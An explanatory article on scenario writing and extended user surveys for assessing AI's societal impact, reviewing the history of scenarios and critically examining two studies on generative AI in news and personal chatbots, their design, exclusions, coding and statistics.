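# Scenario Writing and User Surveys for Assessing the Societal Impact of AI

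## What scenario writing and user surveys are for

Scenario writing and user surveys are research methods for anticipating how an artificial intelligence (AI) tool may affect people and institutions. In scenario writing, participants write short stories about the tool's future, while in user surveys, users answer detailed questions about what has happened to them and what they expect. Regulators, companies and academics use both methods because they have to make decisions about a tool before most of its effects have occurred.

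David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, wrote the classic statement of this difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that scholars cite this "Collingridge dilemma" far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate error and prefer decisions that they can later correct. Genus and Stirling do not list better forecasting among his remedies. Scenario writing and surveys address only the lack of early knowledge, so even an accurate warning achieves little if schools or hospitals can no longer do without the tool.

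Timing is only part of the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than Collingridge did. It cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who focus mainly on uncertainty rather than on the order of events, as Collingridge did.

General-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, is harder to assess than a dialysis machine, which an engineer can test against the one job it has to do. Bengio, Kerema and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review the evidence on these systems for the governments that commissioned the series. The systems' capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, argue that users can prompt such a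 system in endless ways, so much of its impact depends on their habits. An assessor who studies only the model will miss the effects of those habits.

### The main terms

A scenario is a short account of a possible future, with a setting, characters and events that lead to some effect of interest. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) built a shared definition from more than 400 earlier full and partial ones. They define a scenario as a story or narrative description of a possible and plausible future and the external forces at work in it, which belongs to a systematically prepared set of alternatives. One participant's story cannot meet the last condition. In a study with many writers, the set exists only once the researchers bring the stories together.

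In scenario writing, participants write scenarios following the same instructions, and researchers then analyse the texts. "Scenario building" is a wider term that also covers workshops, spoken or filmed scenarios, and stories that the researchers write themselves.

An extended user-perception survey asks users about harms, benefits, values and effects on others, as well as their satisfaction. These surveys often include open-ended questions and are given after real use or in repeated waves. Where a satisfaction survey would ask whether a chatbot solved the problem, an extended survey might also ask whether the user has stopped checking the chatbot's answers or whether a colleague now has to correct them.

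Both methods can feed an impact assessment, a documented process in which an organisation identifies a system's effects on people and society and judges them. Kieslich and colleagues find four faults in current practice:

- Whoever runs the assessment decides which effects count, and a company may dwell on the risks that least disturb its business.
- Most assessments draw on literature reviews, corporate reports or expert judgement, and seldom on the people affected.
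- Assessors favour effects that they can count, which puts human rights at a disadvantage.
- The law asks mainly for known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so few assessors look for new ones.

Their own procedure, scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE), builds scenario writing into risk assessment. They present it as a supplement to existing assessments and concede that it yields no standardised metric. A later article by the same team, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), makes the stronger claim that the success and legitimacy of risk-based regulation depend on methods of anticipation. Regulators do need such methods if they mean to act before harm occurs, but that does not establish that scenario writing is the right one.

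### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what their user wants to know.

Predictive scenarios are written to answer the question "What will happen?" They include plain forecasts and what-if scenarios, which trace the consequences of a stated event. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), for example, uses what-if scenarios about AI. A language model first writes a story about a harm that generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video) causes in the news media. It then rewrites the story as though a law had come into force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles.

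Explorative scenarios describe what can happen, whether through forces outside the user's control or as a possible result of the user's own strategy. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked several groups of stakeholders to imagine the effects of generative AI on the news environment. The stories included new kinds of impact, and the groups differed in the impacts and remedies they described.

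Normative scenarios describe how a specific target can be reached. The writer sets the target first and then works out a path to it, either by adjusting present arrangements or by transforming them. A health ministry might ask how, within ten years, every rural clinic could have an AI diagnostic aid that its doctors can overrule. At a workshop held by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, groups of five wrote AI futures for the next ten years, one utopian, one dystopian and one ambivalent. The exercise came close to normative scenario writing because the utopian group started from a desirable future, though not from a precise target.

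In their typology, Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, while acknowledging that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have called anything predictive a scenario. Scenario writing about AI is mostly explorative. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* defines its aim as imagining outcomes that can guide present action, and explicitly not as accurate prediction.

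### Plausibility, probability and perception

A scenario is plausible if its events could happen and are consistent with one another. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to make the scenario "occurrable". Showing that a scenario is plausible does not establish how probable it is. A story about a cloned voice that tricks a pensioner may be as plausible as one about a chatbot rumour that starts a bank run, even if one event is a thousand times more likely than the other.

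Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the most prominent school, Intuitive Logics, judges rigour by plausibility, while others work with probable or preferred futures. The oil company Shell left probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoning that they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject a strict choice between plausibility and probability and argue for combining them. Their proposal keeps the two concepts distinct, so someone has to supply the probability in a separate step.

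A perceived effect differs from a measured one. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked survey respondents to rate scenarios for severity, plausibility, magnitude and how specifically the harm fell on vulnerable groups. The ratings record respondents' opinions of a described harm that nobody has observed. Even after real use, a student who says an AI tutor raised her marks is reporting a perception. Measuring the effect would require comparing marks with and without the tutor. Perceptions can still have effects of their own. Readers who believe that a newspaper has machines write its articles may cancel their subscriptions, whether or not the belief is true.

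### From RAND to participatory foresight

In the 1950s, Kahn, a physicist and military strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote stories about possible nuclear wars. The term "scenario" came from film. According to the accounts that Spaniol and Rowland collect, Hollywood had already replaced it with "screenplay", but the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario" because he found "screenplay" undignified. Kahn liked the term because it emphasized making a story or myth over making a forecast. By 1968, a RAND author named Brown was complaining about the many rival notions of what a scenario should be.

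In France, Gaston Berger developed a parallel approach, *la prospective*, which used desirable futures to guide public policy. Pierre Wack introduced scenarios into business planning at Shell in 1971, and the 1973 oil shock established the work's reputation. Planners in the Shell tradition relied on group discussion and interpretation, while others used computer simulation.

These early users were generals, officials and managers, but other groups took part later. The labour-relations site worker-participation.eu gives the example of the Mont Fleur scenarios of 1991, which brought many different actors together to consider South Africa after apartheid and drew wide public interest. Participatory foresight is the general name for thinking about possible futures with laypeople and affected groups as well as experts.

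Advocates of anticipatory governance have a political reason for exploring where a technology might lead. They want institutions to do so early enough to change its course. Scholars of responsible innovation made this exploration one of their four aims, along with deliberating with the public, reflecting on the purposes of research, and responding by altering its direction. Genus and Stirling are sceptical about how much of this influences decisions. They note the criticism that public engagement exercises remain marginal and that the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier.

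### Scenarios in computing research

Computing researchers adopted the method late but quickly. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, for work from January 2015 to January 2025. They screened 555 records and excluded 436 based on title and abstract. The most common reason, in 183 cases, was that the researchers had not built scenarios of the future. Often, they used "scenarios" to mean preset test conditions, such as situations a self-driving car might meet. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues read the remaining 119 articles in full and kept 59.

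Of those 59 papers, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of these appeared in 2022 or later. The yearly total averaged about two papers from 2015 to 2020 and reached 15 in 2024. Only two papers used "scenario writing" as their main term, while 33 used "speculative design", so a search for "scenario writing" alone will miss most of the work.

Barnett and colleagues sorted the papers by their main purpose:

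- gathering stakeholders' needs and values (22 papers, 12 of them on AI);
- helping marginalised groups to imagine technological futures (12);
- provoking ethical reflection and critical awareness (10);
- anticipating threats and risks (10);
- exploring perceptions and impacts of novel technologies (5).

The task that most concerns a safety regulator was the main purpose of only about one paper in six. Four of these papers, all from 2024, dealt with threats from AI. The growing number of papers is evidence of the method's popularity, but it gives no reason to think that the stories predict harm accurately.

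The review also graded how much participants shared in the work, using a scale that Delgado and colleagues proposed in 2023. Three papers had no participants besides their authors. The other 56 divide as follows.

| Level | What participants do | Papers | Who created the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose or give feedback | 21 | Experts in 19; experts and non-experts together in 2 |
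| Include | Alter options that researchers drew up | 13 | Experts in 3; non-experts in 2; both in 6; language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | Help to create scenarios, without equal authority | 17 | Experts in 5; non-experts in 5; both in 7 |
| Own | Co-design everything and have authority over the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

Non-experts created or evaluated scenarios in 64% of the papers, but at the most common level of participation, experts wrote nearly all the stories and participants reacted to them. Barnett and colleagues note that gathering needs and values, the most frequent purpose, tended to go with this shallowest form of participation, while work with marginalised communities tended to involve them more deeply. Their sample covers only one library and full papers in English, and it leaves out the social sciences, law and futures studies, where scenarios have a longer history.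 In a separate literature study, *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reach the compatible conclusion that the activities, the involvement of different actors and the type of future all shape which ethical questions come up.

### Whether to ask laypeople

The argument for asking laypeople is that experts tend to overlook effects on lives unlike their own. Kieslich and colleagues cite research to that effect, along with the view that affected communities are "often the foremost experts in the potential harms they regularly encounter". In one project from the 2025 review, Benton, Vasalou and Turner gave social housing tenants a story about smart home devices and let them rework it to fit their own homes. Security engineers know how such devices can fail, but not details of a tenant's home such as who else has a key. The argument is stronger for general-purpose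 AI, since much of its impact depends on what users do with it.

However, laypeople may not know the technology. Someone whose knowledge of chatbots is two years old will write about an outdated tool, and may not think of harms that depend on unfamiliar capabilities. Imagination does not reliably make up for this. The guide of the utopian group at the SCRIPTS workshop had found in earlier workshops that positive visions were often clichés about flying cars and household robots, or assumed that well-informed people automatically decide well.

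The objection is strongest for harms that depend on technical detail and weakest for those that depend on daily life. Researchers can partly answer it by briefing participants on what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing, as SSE requires. But the briefing introduces its own bias, because participants write about what they have just read. Kieslich and colleagues warn that slanted instructions produce an equally slanted set of themes. If the briefing focuses on fake news, a large number of stories about fake news is weak evidence that participants would have worried about it unprompted.

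## How a scenario-writing study is run

A scenario-writing study is a survey in which participants write a short piece of fiction. They first give some background about themselves and read a task and a briefing on the technology. They then write their story and answer questions about it. The researchers discard the stories they cannot use and analyse the rest.

Two studies by the same team show the procedure in detail. For *Anticipating Impacts*, the team collected stories about generative AI and the news from residents of the European Union in August and September 2023. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), the team asked residents of the United States to write about personal chatbots.

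SSE grew out of these two studies and a third on policy, and its design is now less fixed than that of either of the first two. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* presents it as a flexible method that works best with participants of varied expertise and experience. In their 2026 article, Kieslich and colleagues recommend it to scientists, policymakers and legislators. An assessor can run it as a survey or a workshop, but its core, as Kieslich and colleagues described it in 2024, is a writing task that each participant completes alone.

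### The writing task

Both tasks asked for a fictional story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in the writer's own society. The story needed a setting, characters with motives and goals, and a plot in which actions and events lead to some effect. Because the story needs a plot, participants have to work out who uses the tool, why, and how someone comes to suffer from it, instead of just naming a harm such as "misinformation".

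Participants in the news study were asked only for "risks or negative impacts". Those in the chatbot study were asked for effects of any kind, because Kieslich and colleagues did not want to force them to think only about harm, and about half of their stories described a harm. A researcher who asks only for harms will probably collect more of them for the same money, but the stories cannot show whether participants expect more harm than good, because the instructions ruled out the good.

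In the news study, news consumers, content creators and technology developers also each had to write about a main character from their own group. The team added this rule after participants in an online pre-test had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters. The rule makes the writing easier, but it also makes the groups harder to compare, because the character changes along with the writer's group. For example, news consumers wrote more about well-being than the others did, which *Anticipating Impacts* attributes to their imagining a character who uses the technology. A developer told to write about a news consumer might have done the same. Researchers could test this by assigning characters at random, but the stories would be less convincing. The chatbot study let participants choose the character.

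The time horizon also limits which harms can appear. Participants can picture their own job and town five years from now, but a harm that takes fifteen years to build up will rarely fit into a five-year story. Tech Policy Press' *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* describes a workshop exercise set over the 25 years to 2049. Participants received one of four paths for society (growth, collapse, continuation or transformation), mapped out how AI tools might affect it and then wrote a policy in response. A longer horizon leaves room for slow effects, but nobody can tell participants what technology will exist in 2049.

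A task that names a sector narrows the stories further. No participant in the news study mentioned the environmental costs of AI, although experts often list them. The team attributes this partly to the task, which directed attention to the media, and partly to low public awareness. A harm's absence from the stories is therefore weak evidence that participants consider it unimportant.

### The briefing

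Participants then read about the technology. The briefing in *Anticipating Impacts* explained that generative AI can rewrite, summarise, translate and personalise text, hold conversations, and make images and videos, and gave sample prompts. It listed three limitations: inaccurate output, an inability to cite sources accurately, and bias from training data. For the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues kept inaccuracy and bias, added privacy and a poor grasp of context, and included a screenshot of ChatGPT.

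Participants may have repeated some of the briefing in their stories. In the news study, inaccuracy was an especially common worry, and the briefing had listed it first among the limitations, though participants may well have worried about it anyway. Neither study randomly assigned participants to different briefings, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Both briefings also contained little about the future. In the news study, the section on trends stated only that more than 100 million people could already use the technology and that access would keep growing. The chatbot briefing had no such section. Neither covered how much more capable the systems might become, so a participant could easily write a story set in 2028 about more people using the tools of 2023. When a technology is improving quickly, an assessor would do better to brief separate groups on contrasting assumptions about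 its capabilities. That would steer the stories more, but openly, and the assessor could compare the results.

### Length, pay and the bonus

The survey software rejected stories shorter than 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words, so participants could submit little more than half the requested length. This minimum keeps out one-line answers but does not guarantee a developed plot.

Participants in the news study received £11, based on the Dutch minimum wage and the time the team expected them to need. In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues paid participants $9.75 for an average of 45 minutes' work, or about $13 an hour. In both studies, the researchers promised a bonus of £2 or $2 for the best tenth of the stories. They judged the stories themselves and told participants in advance that stories should be creative, believable and plausible, and in the news study also specific.

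Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus, which made it worth about 20 pence or 20 cents on average, so the money alone probably had little effect on what people wrote. The criteria may matter more, because everybody reads them before writing. Asking for creativity encourages drama. Asking for plausibility discourages events the writer thinks unlikely, so a participant who has a rare catastrophe in mind has good reason to choose a more ordinary harm. Researchers who want stories about rare harms should therefore ask for them explicitly and explain that an unlikely event can still be plausible.

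### Questions before and after the story

After writing their stories, participants in the news study explained in at least 50 words what could reduce the risks they had described and who should be responsible. They then read about a rule from the draft EU AI Act that would require organisations to disclose their use of generative AI, and said whether it would change their scenario. In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues asked participants to explain, also in at least 50 words, why the effects mattered to them and how those effects related to their ideas of how society should be.

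These answers supply what a story may leave out. If a character loses her job to a chatbot, the story alone may not show whether its writer minds the lost income or the lost craft. When asked about remedies, participants also proposed measures that had not appeared in the stories, among them independent oversight, copyright protection and restricted access to the technology. The disclosure question usefully tests a rule against a specific chain of events. However, participants saw only one rule, so their support for it does not show that they would prefer it to other measures.

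Questions that participants answer before writing can influence their stories. Both studies measured attitudes to AI first. In the chatbot study, participants also reported beforehand how often people threatened them, gave them poor service or treated them with less respect than others. Kieslich and colleagues later compared the stories of people with more and less experience of discrimination. The earlier questions may have brought that experience to mind. Asking them after the story would have avoided this.

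### Recruitment

The researchers recruited participants for both studies through Prolific, a company whose registered members take part in studies for pay. Before the main round of *Anticipating Impacts*, they tested the task in two in-person workshops with more than 30 people and then online with 30 participants in the Netherlands. They recruited 52 people for each of the three groups. Content creators had worked in journalism, in copywriting, marketing or communications, or in creative writing. "Technology developers" were people who gave information technology as their employment sector. That sector includes many people who have never built an AI system, so the group's security concerns don't represent those of AI engineers.

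In a trial launch, the fixed fee drew a disproportionate number of participants from low-income countries, where it is worth more. The team therefore sorted the EU countries into three bands by average salary and recruited equally from each. Even so, 46 of the 119 participants in the final sample came from Poland and Portugal.

Both studies required fluent English, though participants in the news study could write in their own language, and the team translated those stories by machine. Of the news study's 119 final participants, 84 had at least a bachelor's degree and 106 were White. A few wrote about old people falling for political fakes, but the average ages of the three groups, which ranged from 30 to 35, suggest that few participants were old themselves. The American sample was more mixed. Of its 106 participants, 51 were White and 59 had at least a bachelor's degree. Kieslich and colleagues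 acknowledge that an online panel cannot reach people with poor digital skills, who may be among those a chatbot most easily misleads.

The researchers in the chatbot study aimed for about 100 participants, following a statistical rule of thumb of ten people for each of the nine characteristics they wanted to relate to the stories. They concede that this may still be too few. The rule also doesn't help determine how complete a catalogue of harms is. To judge that, researchers would have to check whether the last stories they read still contained new harms.

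### Excluding off-topic and AI-written stories

The numbers for the two studies, with the news study divided by group, are as follows.

| Group | Collected | Off topic | Suspected AI authorship | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 52 | 12 | 5 | 35 |
| Content creators | 52 | 4 | 7 | 41 |
| Technology developers | 52 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| News study, total | 156 | 20 | 17 | 119 |
| Chatbot study | 135 | 15 | 14 | 106 |

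The researchers counted a story as off topic if it did not deal with the technology or, in the news study, with the news. This filter removed almost a quarter of the news consumers' stories but only one in thirteen from each of the other groups, so it removed a larger share of stories from the laypeople whom the method is supposed to bring in. Some of them may have misunderstood what generative AI is, which an assessor would want to know, since people who misunderstand a tool may also misuse it.

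AI authorship is harder to establish. Both studies disabled pasting into the text box, so that anyone using a chatbot would have to retype its story. Kieslich and colleagues also forbade AI assistance in the chatbot study and asked participants to confirm that they had not used it. In the news study, the team then marked stories by four criteria and removed those that met at least two:

- GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, gave a likelihood of 50% or more.
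- The participant took less than 20 minutes to write the story.
- The participant spent less than two minutes on the instructions.
- The researchers thought the story resembled those that ChatGPT produced when they gave it the same task.

Each of these checks can go wrong. GPTZero's developers trained it mostly on English, so it is less accurate in other languages. Participants can easily ask a chatbot to write in Polish, though the team assumed that cheats would submit English text because the instructions were in English. The 20-minute limit was the least time that people in the workshops had needed to write a reasonable story, but a practised copywriter may be faster, and a cheat can leave the page open until the time has passed. Someone who gets through the instructions quickly may just be a fast reader. Human stories will often share a structure with ChatGPT's because every participant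 received the same template of setting, characters and plot.

Requiring two flags protects people who trigger only one, but the flags are not independent, so a fast, fluent writer may trigger both time-limit flags without any help from AI. Someone who cheats carefully may not trigger any flags.

The chatbot study used only GPTZero, with a stricter threshold of 80%, but gave participants a chance to respond. The researchers contacted 16 people, and 14 withdrew without disputing the suspicion. Their withdrawal is better evidence than a score, and many of them had probably used a chatbot. But some may have withdrawn because they saw no way to prove their innocence or did not think a few dollars worth an argument. The two who stayed may or may not have used a chatbot.

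Among the on-topic stories, the two procedures removed similar shares, 17 of 136 and 14 of 120. This agreement does not show that either is accurate, because both used the same detector and the true number of AI-written stories is unknown. AI-written stories that remain in the sample will tend to repeat familiar themes, making those themes look more widely held than they are. A wrongly excluded story may have been the only one to mention an unusual harm. A careful team would analyse its material twice, with and without the suspect stories, and report any theme that depends on them.

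### Online writing and workshops

Online writing suits researchers who want many independent stories. Participants do not hear one another's ideas, so a confident speaker cannot steer the group towards one theme. If ten people describe the same harm, they did not copy it from each other, though they may all have taken it from the briefing or the news.

Workshops give participants more time than online studies do, and more chance to correct misunderstandings. The University of Sheffield's *Socio-technical Scenarios Tool User Guide* recommends collaborative sessions totalling about ten hours, with time for feedback between stages, and aims for consensus among participants with different interests. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka tried a workshop method for AI in healthcare and social welfare with 26 practitioners from two British organisations, including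 managers, data scientists and frontline care professionals. In a workshop like this, a care worker can immediately explain why a data scientist's plan would fail on a night shift. If an online participant misunderstands the technology, nobody is there to correct them, and the researchers may later have to discard the story.

Consensus is useful for planning but risky when looking for unusual harms, because a group may drop an idea that only one person takes seriously. The facilitator also influences the stories. At the SCRIPTS workshop, a science-fiction expert supported each group, but the groups could not choose whether their stories would be hopeful, so the mood of the stories is not evidence of what the participants expected.

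*Anticipating sociotechnical and ethical challenges of future digital mental health technologies* describes a much longer process than the 45-minute survey, a three-year project that produced two short science-fiction stories. The project's key findings concern how the experience affected the scientific team. A team may learn a good deal from two carefully made stories, but it cannot learn from them how concerns vary across a population.

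Workshops can also reach people whom panels miss. Kieslich and colleagues recommend holding them in person with vulnerable groups, for instance in cooperation with non-profit organisations. The best compromise is probably to have participants write alone first and discuss the stories afterwards, so that researchers have each person's own idea before the group begins to agree.

### Objections to SSE and the replies

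In their 2024 paper, Kieslich and colleagues discuss several objections to SSE, including that companies and standards bodies have little reason to adopt it because they prefer fixed metrics, which it does not provide. They reply that goodwill will not be enough and that policymakers should make methods like SSE a mandatory part of impact assessment. A mandate would get the studies done, but it would not make them comparable. If one company asks only about harms and another asks about effects of any kind, a regulator cannot rank their products by the number of harms in the stories. A law would also have to prescribe a common task, briefing and sampling plan, which would remove some of the flexibility advertised in the guidebook.

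Another objection is that the method is expensive, because researchers have to pay enough participants to cover a wide range of effects and then spend time analysing what they wrote. The team answers that protecting people from harm need not be cheap. A stronger answer would be that their 156 stories, at £11 each, cost about £1,700 before bonuses and the panel's fees, which is very little for a company that sells an AI product. The researchers' time is the larger expense, and it grows with every story.

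SSE is open to marginalised groups in principle, but some of their members may be unable or unwilling to take part. Kieslich and colleagues advise researchers to build trust, learn the group's history, leave room for its own solutions and include colleagues from different cultural backgrounds in both design and analysis. The advice is sound, but neither of the two studies followed it in full, since both relied on a commercial panel. It also doesn't help with people who refuse to take part. An assessor can only state who is missing and look for their concerns by other means.

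The team answers the objection that instructions bias the stories only by saying that researchers should think carefully about what and how much they tell participants. Researchers can't tell how strong the bias is just by thinking about it, but they could measure it by randomly varying the task. This is easy in an online survey, where the software can show each participant a different version.

Finally, the stories may be wrong about technology, law or society. *Anticipating Impacts* notes, for example, that some participants wanted a total ban on generative AI tools, which might conflict with freedom of expression. The team proposes having experts, or a fresh sample of the public, check the stories for plausibility and rate the severity and likelihood of the harms. Neither study included this step before the analysis.

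## From stories to findings

After discarding the unusable stories, researchers have about a hundred short texts, which can describe the same impact in different ways. For example, one writer describes a newspaper laying off its staff and another describes a freelance reporter who no longer gets work, but both are writing about job loss. Researchers use thematic analysis to bring such passages together. They read the texts closely, label passages with short codes and group the codes into themes.

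For *Anticipating Impacts*, two of the three authors separately read the same 30 stories, ten from each group of participants, and created codes as they read, a step called open coding. They then compared their lists and combined all their codes into one. One of them coded the other 89 stories alone, adding a code whenever something new came up. Every relevant passage went into a shared document, which all three authors read before settling the final list of codes in three long meetings.

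In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues also used open coding, but they went on to count how many stories contained each type of effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a participant submits the following (invented) story.

It is 2028. Jana edits a regional newspaper in Brno. Her publisher has dismissed four reporters and bought a program that writes articles about council meetings. One evening the program writes that the council has voted to close the hospital, when it voted to repaint it. Jana, alone on the night shift, publishes the article without reading it. By morning a crowd has smashed the mayor's windows, and Jana can no longer sleep.

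Two coders might label it like this, ending with codes and themes from the news study.

| Passage | First coder | Second coder | Merged code | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher dismisses four reporters | job loss | cost-cutting | job loss | labour |
| The program misreports the vote | error | false news | accuracy | media quality |
| Jana publishes the article unread | no checking | overwork | lack of fact-checking | media quality |
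| The crowd smashes windows | unrest | violence | real-world conflict | social cohesion |
| Jana cannot sleep | (no code) | stress | mental harm | well-being |

The first coder overlooked Jana's insomnia, so without the second coder the story would not have counted towards mental harm. The coders would also note whether each effect falls on an individual, an organisation or society, and whether the people who caused it acted from malice, negligence or good intentions. In this story, Jana was negligent and nobody was malicious.

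The story counts once toward each of the five codes, however many sentences relate to that code. This makes stories comparable but discards the order of events. In this story, the dismissals led to the error. In another, an error might cause a scandal that leads to dismissals. The two stories would look much the same in a table of counts, although they need different remedies. Researchers who want to advise on prevention should therefore also record which effect leads to which.

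### The news study: shared and unshared effects

*Anticipating Impacts* identifies 50 specific effects and groups them into ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Concerns about media quality came up in nearly every story. The study uses words such as "frequently" and "some" to describe how common the effects were, and doesn't give a count for each.

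Nine effects appeared in all three groups: job loss, inaccuracy, sensationalism, bias, difficulty in telling fact from fiction, fake news, political consequences, polarisation and poor literacy. The team is unsurprised that everybody wrote about disinformation and jobs, since both are prominent in public debate. Another 21 effects appeared in two groups, and 20 in only one:

- **News consumers (11):** mental harm, changing job roles, loss of orientation, machine autonomy, copyright, superficiality, ethics, cybersecurity, media fatigue, a monopoly of opinion and loss of critical engagement.
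- **Technology developers (5):** loss of control, freedom of expression, lack of regulation, journalistic integrity and hacking.
- **Content creators (4):** blurring of journalism and advertising, lack of explainability, information chaos and public dissatisfaction.

The team takes these differences as support for recruiting people with different roles. That is reasonable for broad patterns, such as the news consumers' greater concern with trust, but the list of unshared effects is weak evidence because an effect can appear in only one group by chance. If 1% of people in every group would write about a certain effect, and it appears in at least one of the 119 stories, there is a 64% chance that it appears in only one group's stories.

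The list also depends on how the coders divided the effects. "Hacking" appears only among developers and "cybersecurity" only among news consumers, yet the study illustrates the security theme with a news consumer's story about a hacked radio station. If the team had merged the two codes, the list would have had one effect common to both groups instead of two that each appeared in only one. Media quality accounts for 16 of the 50 effects, perhaps partly because the coders study media and communication. They could distinguish clickbait from sensationalism, whereas a psychiatrist might have divided "mental harm" into five codes and used only two for media quality.

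The stories are more informative about causes. In some, a malicious actor, often a right-wing or populist party, spreads fakes. In others, a newsroom under economic pressure publishes errors because it doesn't check AI text. Polarisation and other damage to social cohesion were mostly the final result. Several Polish participants linked disinformation to Russia's war on Ukraine, which shows how much a writer's surroundings can shape a story.

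According to the team, the stories also added to earlier lists of AI harms, especially the economic pressures and moral dilemmas of media workers. The dilemmas do seem new. One character has to choose between using an unreliable tool for an article and doing slower research himself. The economic concern was less new, since experts in workshops run by Irene Solaiman and colleagues had already listed labour and creativity among the areas to evaluate.

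Many participants wrote remedies into their stories without being asked. The team sorted these and the answers to the later question about remedies into technical fixes, collective action, legal action and a return to better journalism. Developers favoured technical fixes by a wide margin. Protest and social movements were common in the stories, but nobody proposed them when asked directly what could be done, most likely because writers needed a hero and a turning point for their plots. Researchers should check the protests in the stories against the direct answers before treating them as a policy preference.

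### What a disclosure duty would change

The team sorted the answers to the question about disclosing generative AI use into seven categories. These were the three main ones.

| Expected effect of the duty | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 (39%) | 13 (34%) | 17 (44%) |
| Partial | 9 (27%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |
| None | 5 (15%) | 11 (29%) | 7 (18%) |

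The other participants were unsure, expected a small effect, expected the same outcome by another route, or thought the duty did not apply to their story.

Participants who expected a high effect mostly thought that labels would help readers recognise fake news. The sceptics said that readers would stop noticing the labels, that nobody could enforce the duty and that malicious actors would ignore it. Some participants who expected a partial effect compared the labels to warnings on cigarette packets. Others in that group pointed out that AI text would be cheaper than human writing even with a label.

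*Anticipating Impacts* describes content creators as a bit more sceptical than the others, but the gap between the 11 creators and the five news consumers is small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, each participant judged the duty against their own plot. A label could well have stopped Jana's readers from trusting the article about the hospital, but it would do nothing against a foreign intelligence service that leaves it off. The overall percentages therefore depend on how many participants wrote about villains and how many about careless newsrooms. A regulator would learn more from separate results for each kind of plot.

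### The chatbot study: personal benefits and social costs

In the chatbot study, 51 of the 106 stories were about private everyday life, 21 about business and 15 about creative work. Smaller numbers dealt with medicine, education, law, politics and science. The effects divided as follows, and one story could count in several cells.

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 (44.3%) | 40 (37.7%) |
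| For society | 5 (4.7%) | 26 (24.5%) |

The personal benefits included companionship, confidence, faster learning and time saved at work. The few social benefits included easier translation between cultures and stronger collective action. Characters also lost their creativity, critical thinking, privacy or jobs, while society suffered mass unemployment, misinformation and the growing power of a few technology companies.

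Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people see a lot of value in chatbots for themselves but fear the consequences for society. The gap between 5 and 26 probably reflects what participants expected rather than the story form. A 300-word story about one character has little room for society, which limits good and bad social effects equally. Trouble makes a better plot than contentment, but that should have produced more personal harms than personal benefits, and it did not. The gap may also reflect what participants had read, since the news covers mass unemployment more often than a gradual improvement in translation.

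Kieslich and colleagues also observe that most participants worried about how people would use chatbots and come to depend on them, not about chatbots malfunctioning. This finding is useful for regulation because a law that only makes chatbots more reliable would not address most of these concerns.

### The writers' backgrounds

Kieslich and colleagues then tested whether the writers' backgrounds predicted what they wrote. They used two logistic regression models, which estimate how each characteristic relates to the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. One model predicted whether a story contained any desirable effect, and the other whether it contained any undesirable effect. Both used nine characteristics: gender, race, age, education, income, experience of discrimination, interest in AI, consumption of AI news and use of chatbots.

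Only one of the 18 estimates was statistically significant. Of the 51 White participants, 30 (59%) described an undesirable effect, compared with 24 of the 55 others (44%). After adjustment for the other characteristics, White participants had about 2.7 times the odds of describing one (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.9). Participants with more experience of discrimination described desirable effects less often (39% versus 51%), but this difference was not significant.

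The authors call the analysis underpowered, meaning the sample was too small to detect real differences reliably. They had followed the rule of ten participants per characteristic, but statisticians usually apply that rule to the rarer of the two outcomes. Only 47 stories contained a desirable effect, or about five per characteristic. Even if the true shares were 59% and 44%, a simple comparison of groups this small would find a significant difference only about one time in three.

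A small study can also produce false positives. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, 18 independent tests would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result. None of the models was significant as a whole. The result on race surprised Kieslich and colleagues, who suggest following it up with interviews. It should not be used as a basis for policy until someone repeats it in a larger sample.

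### What a count means

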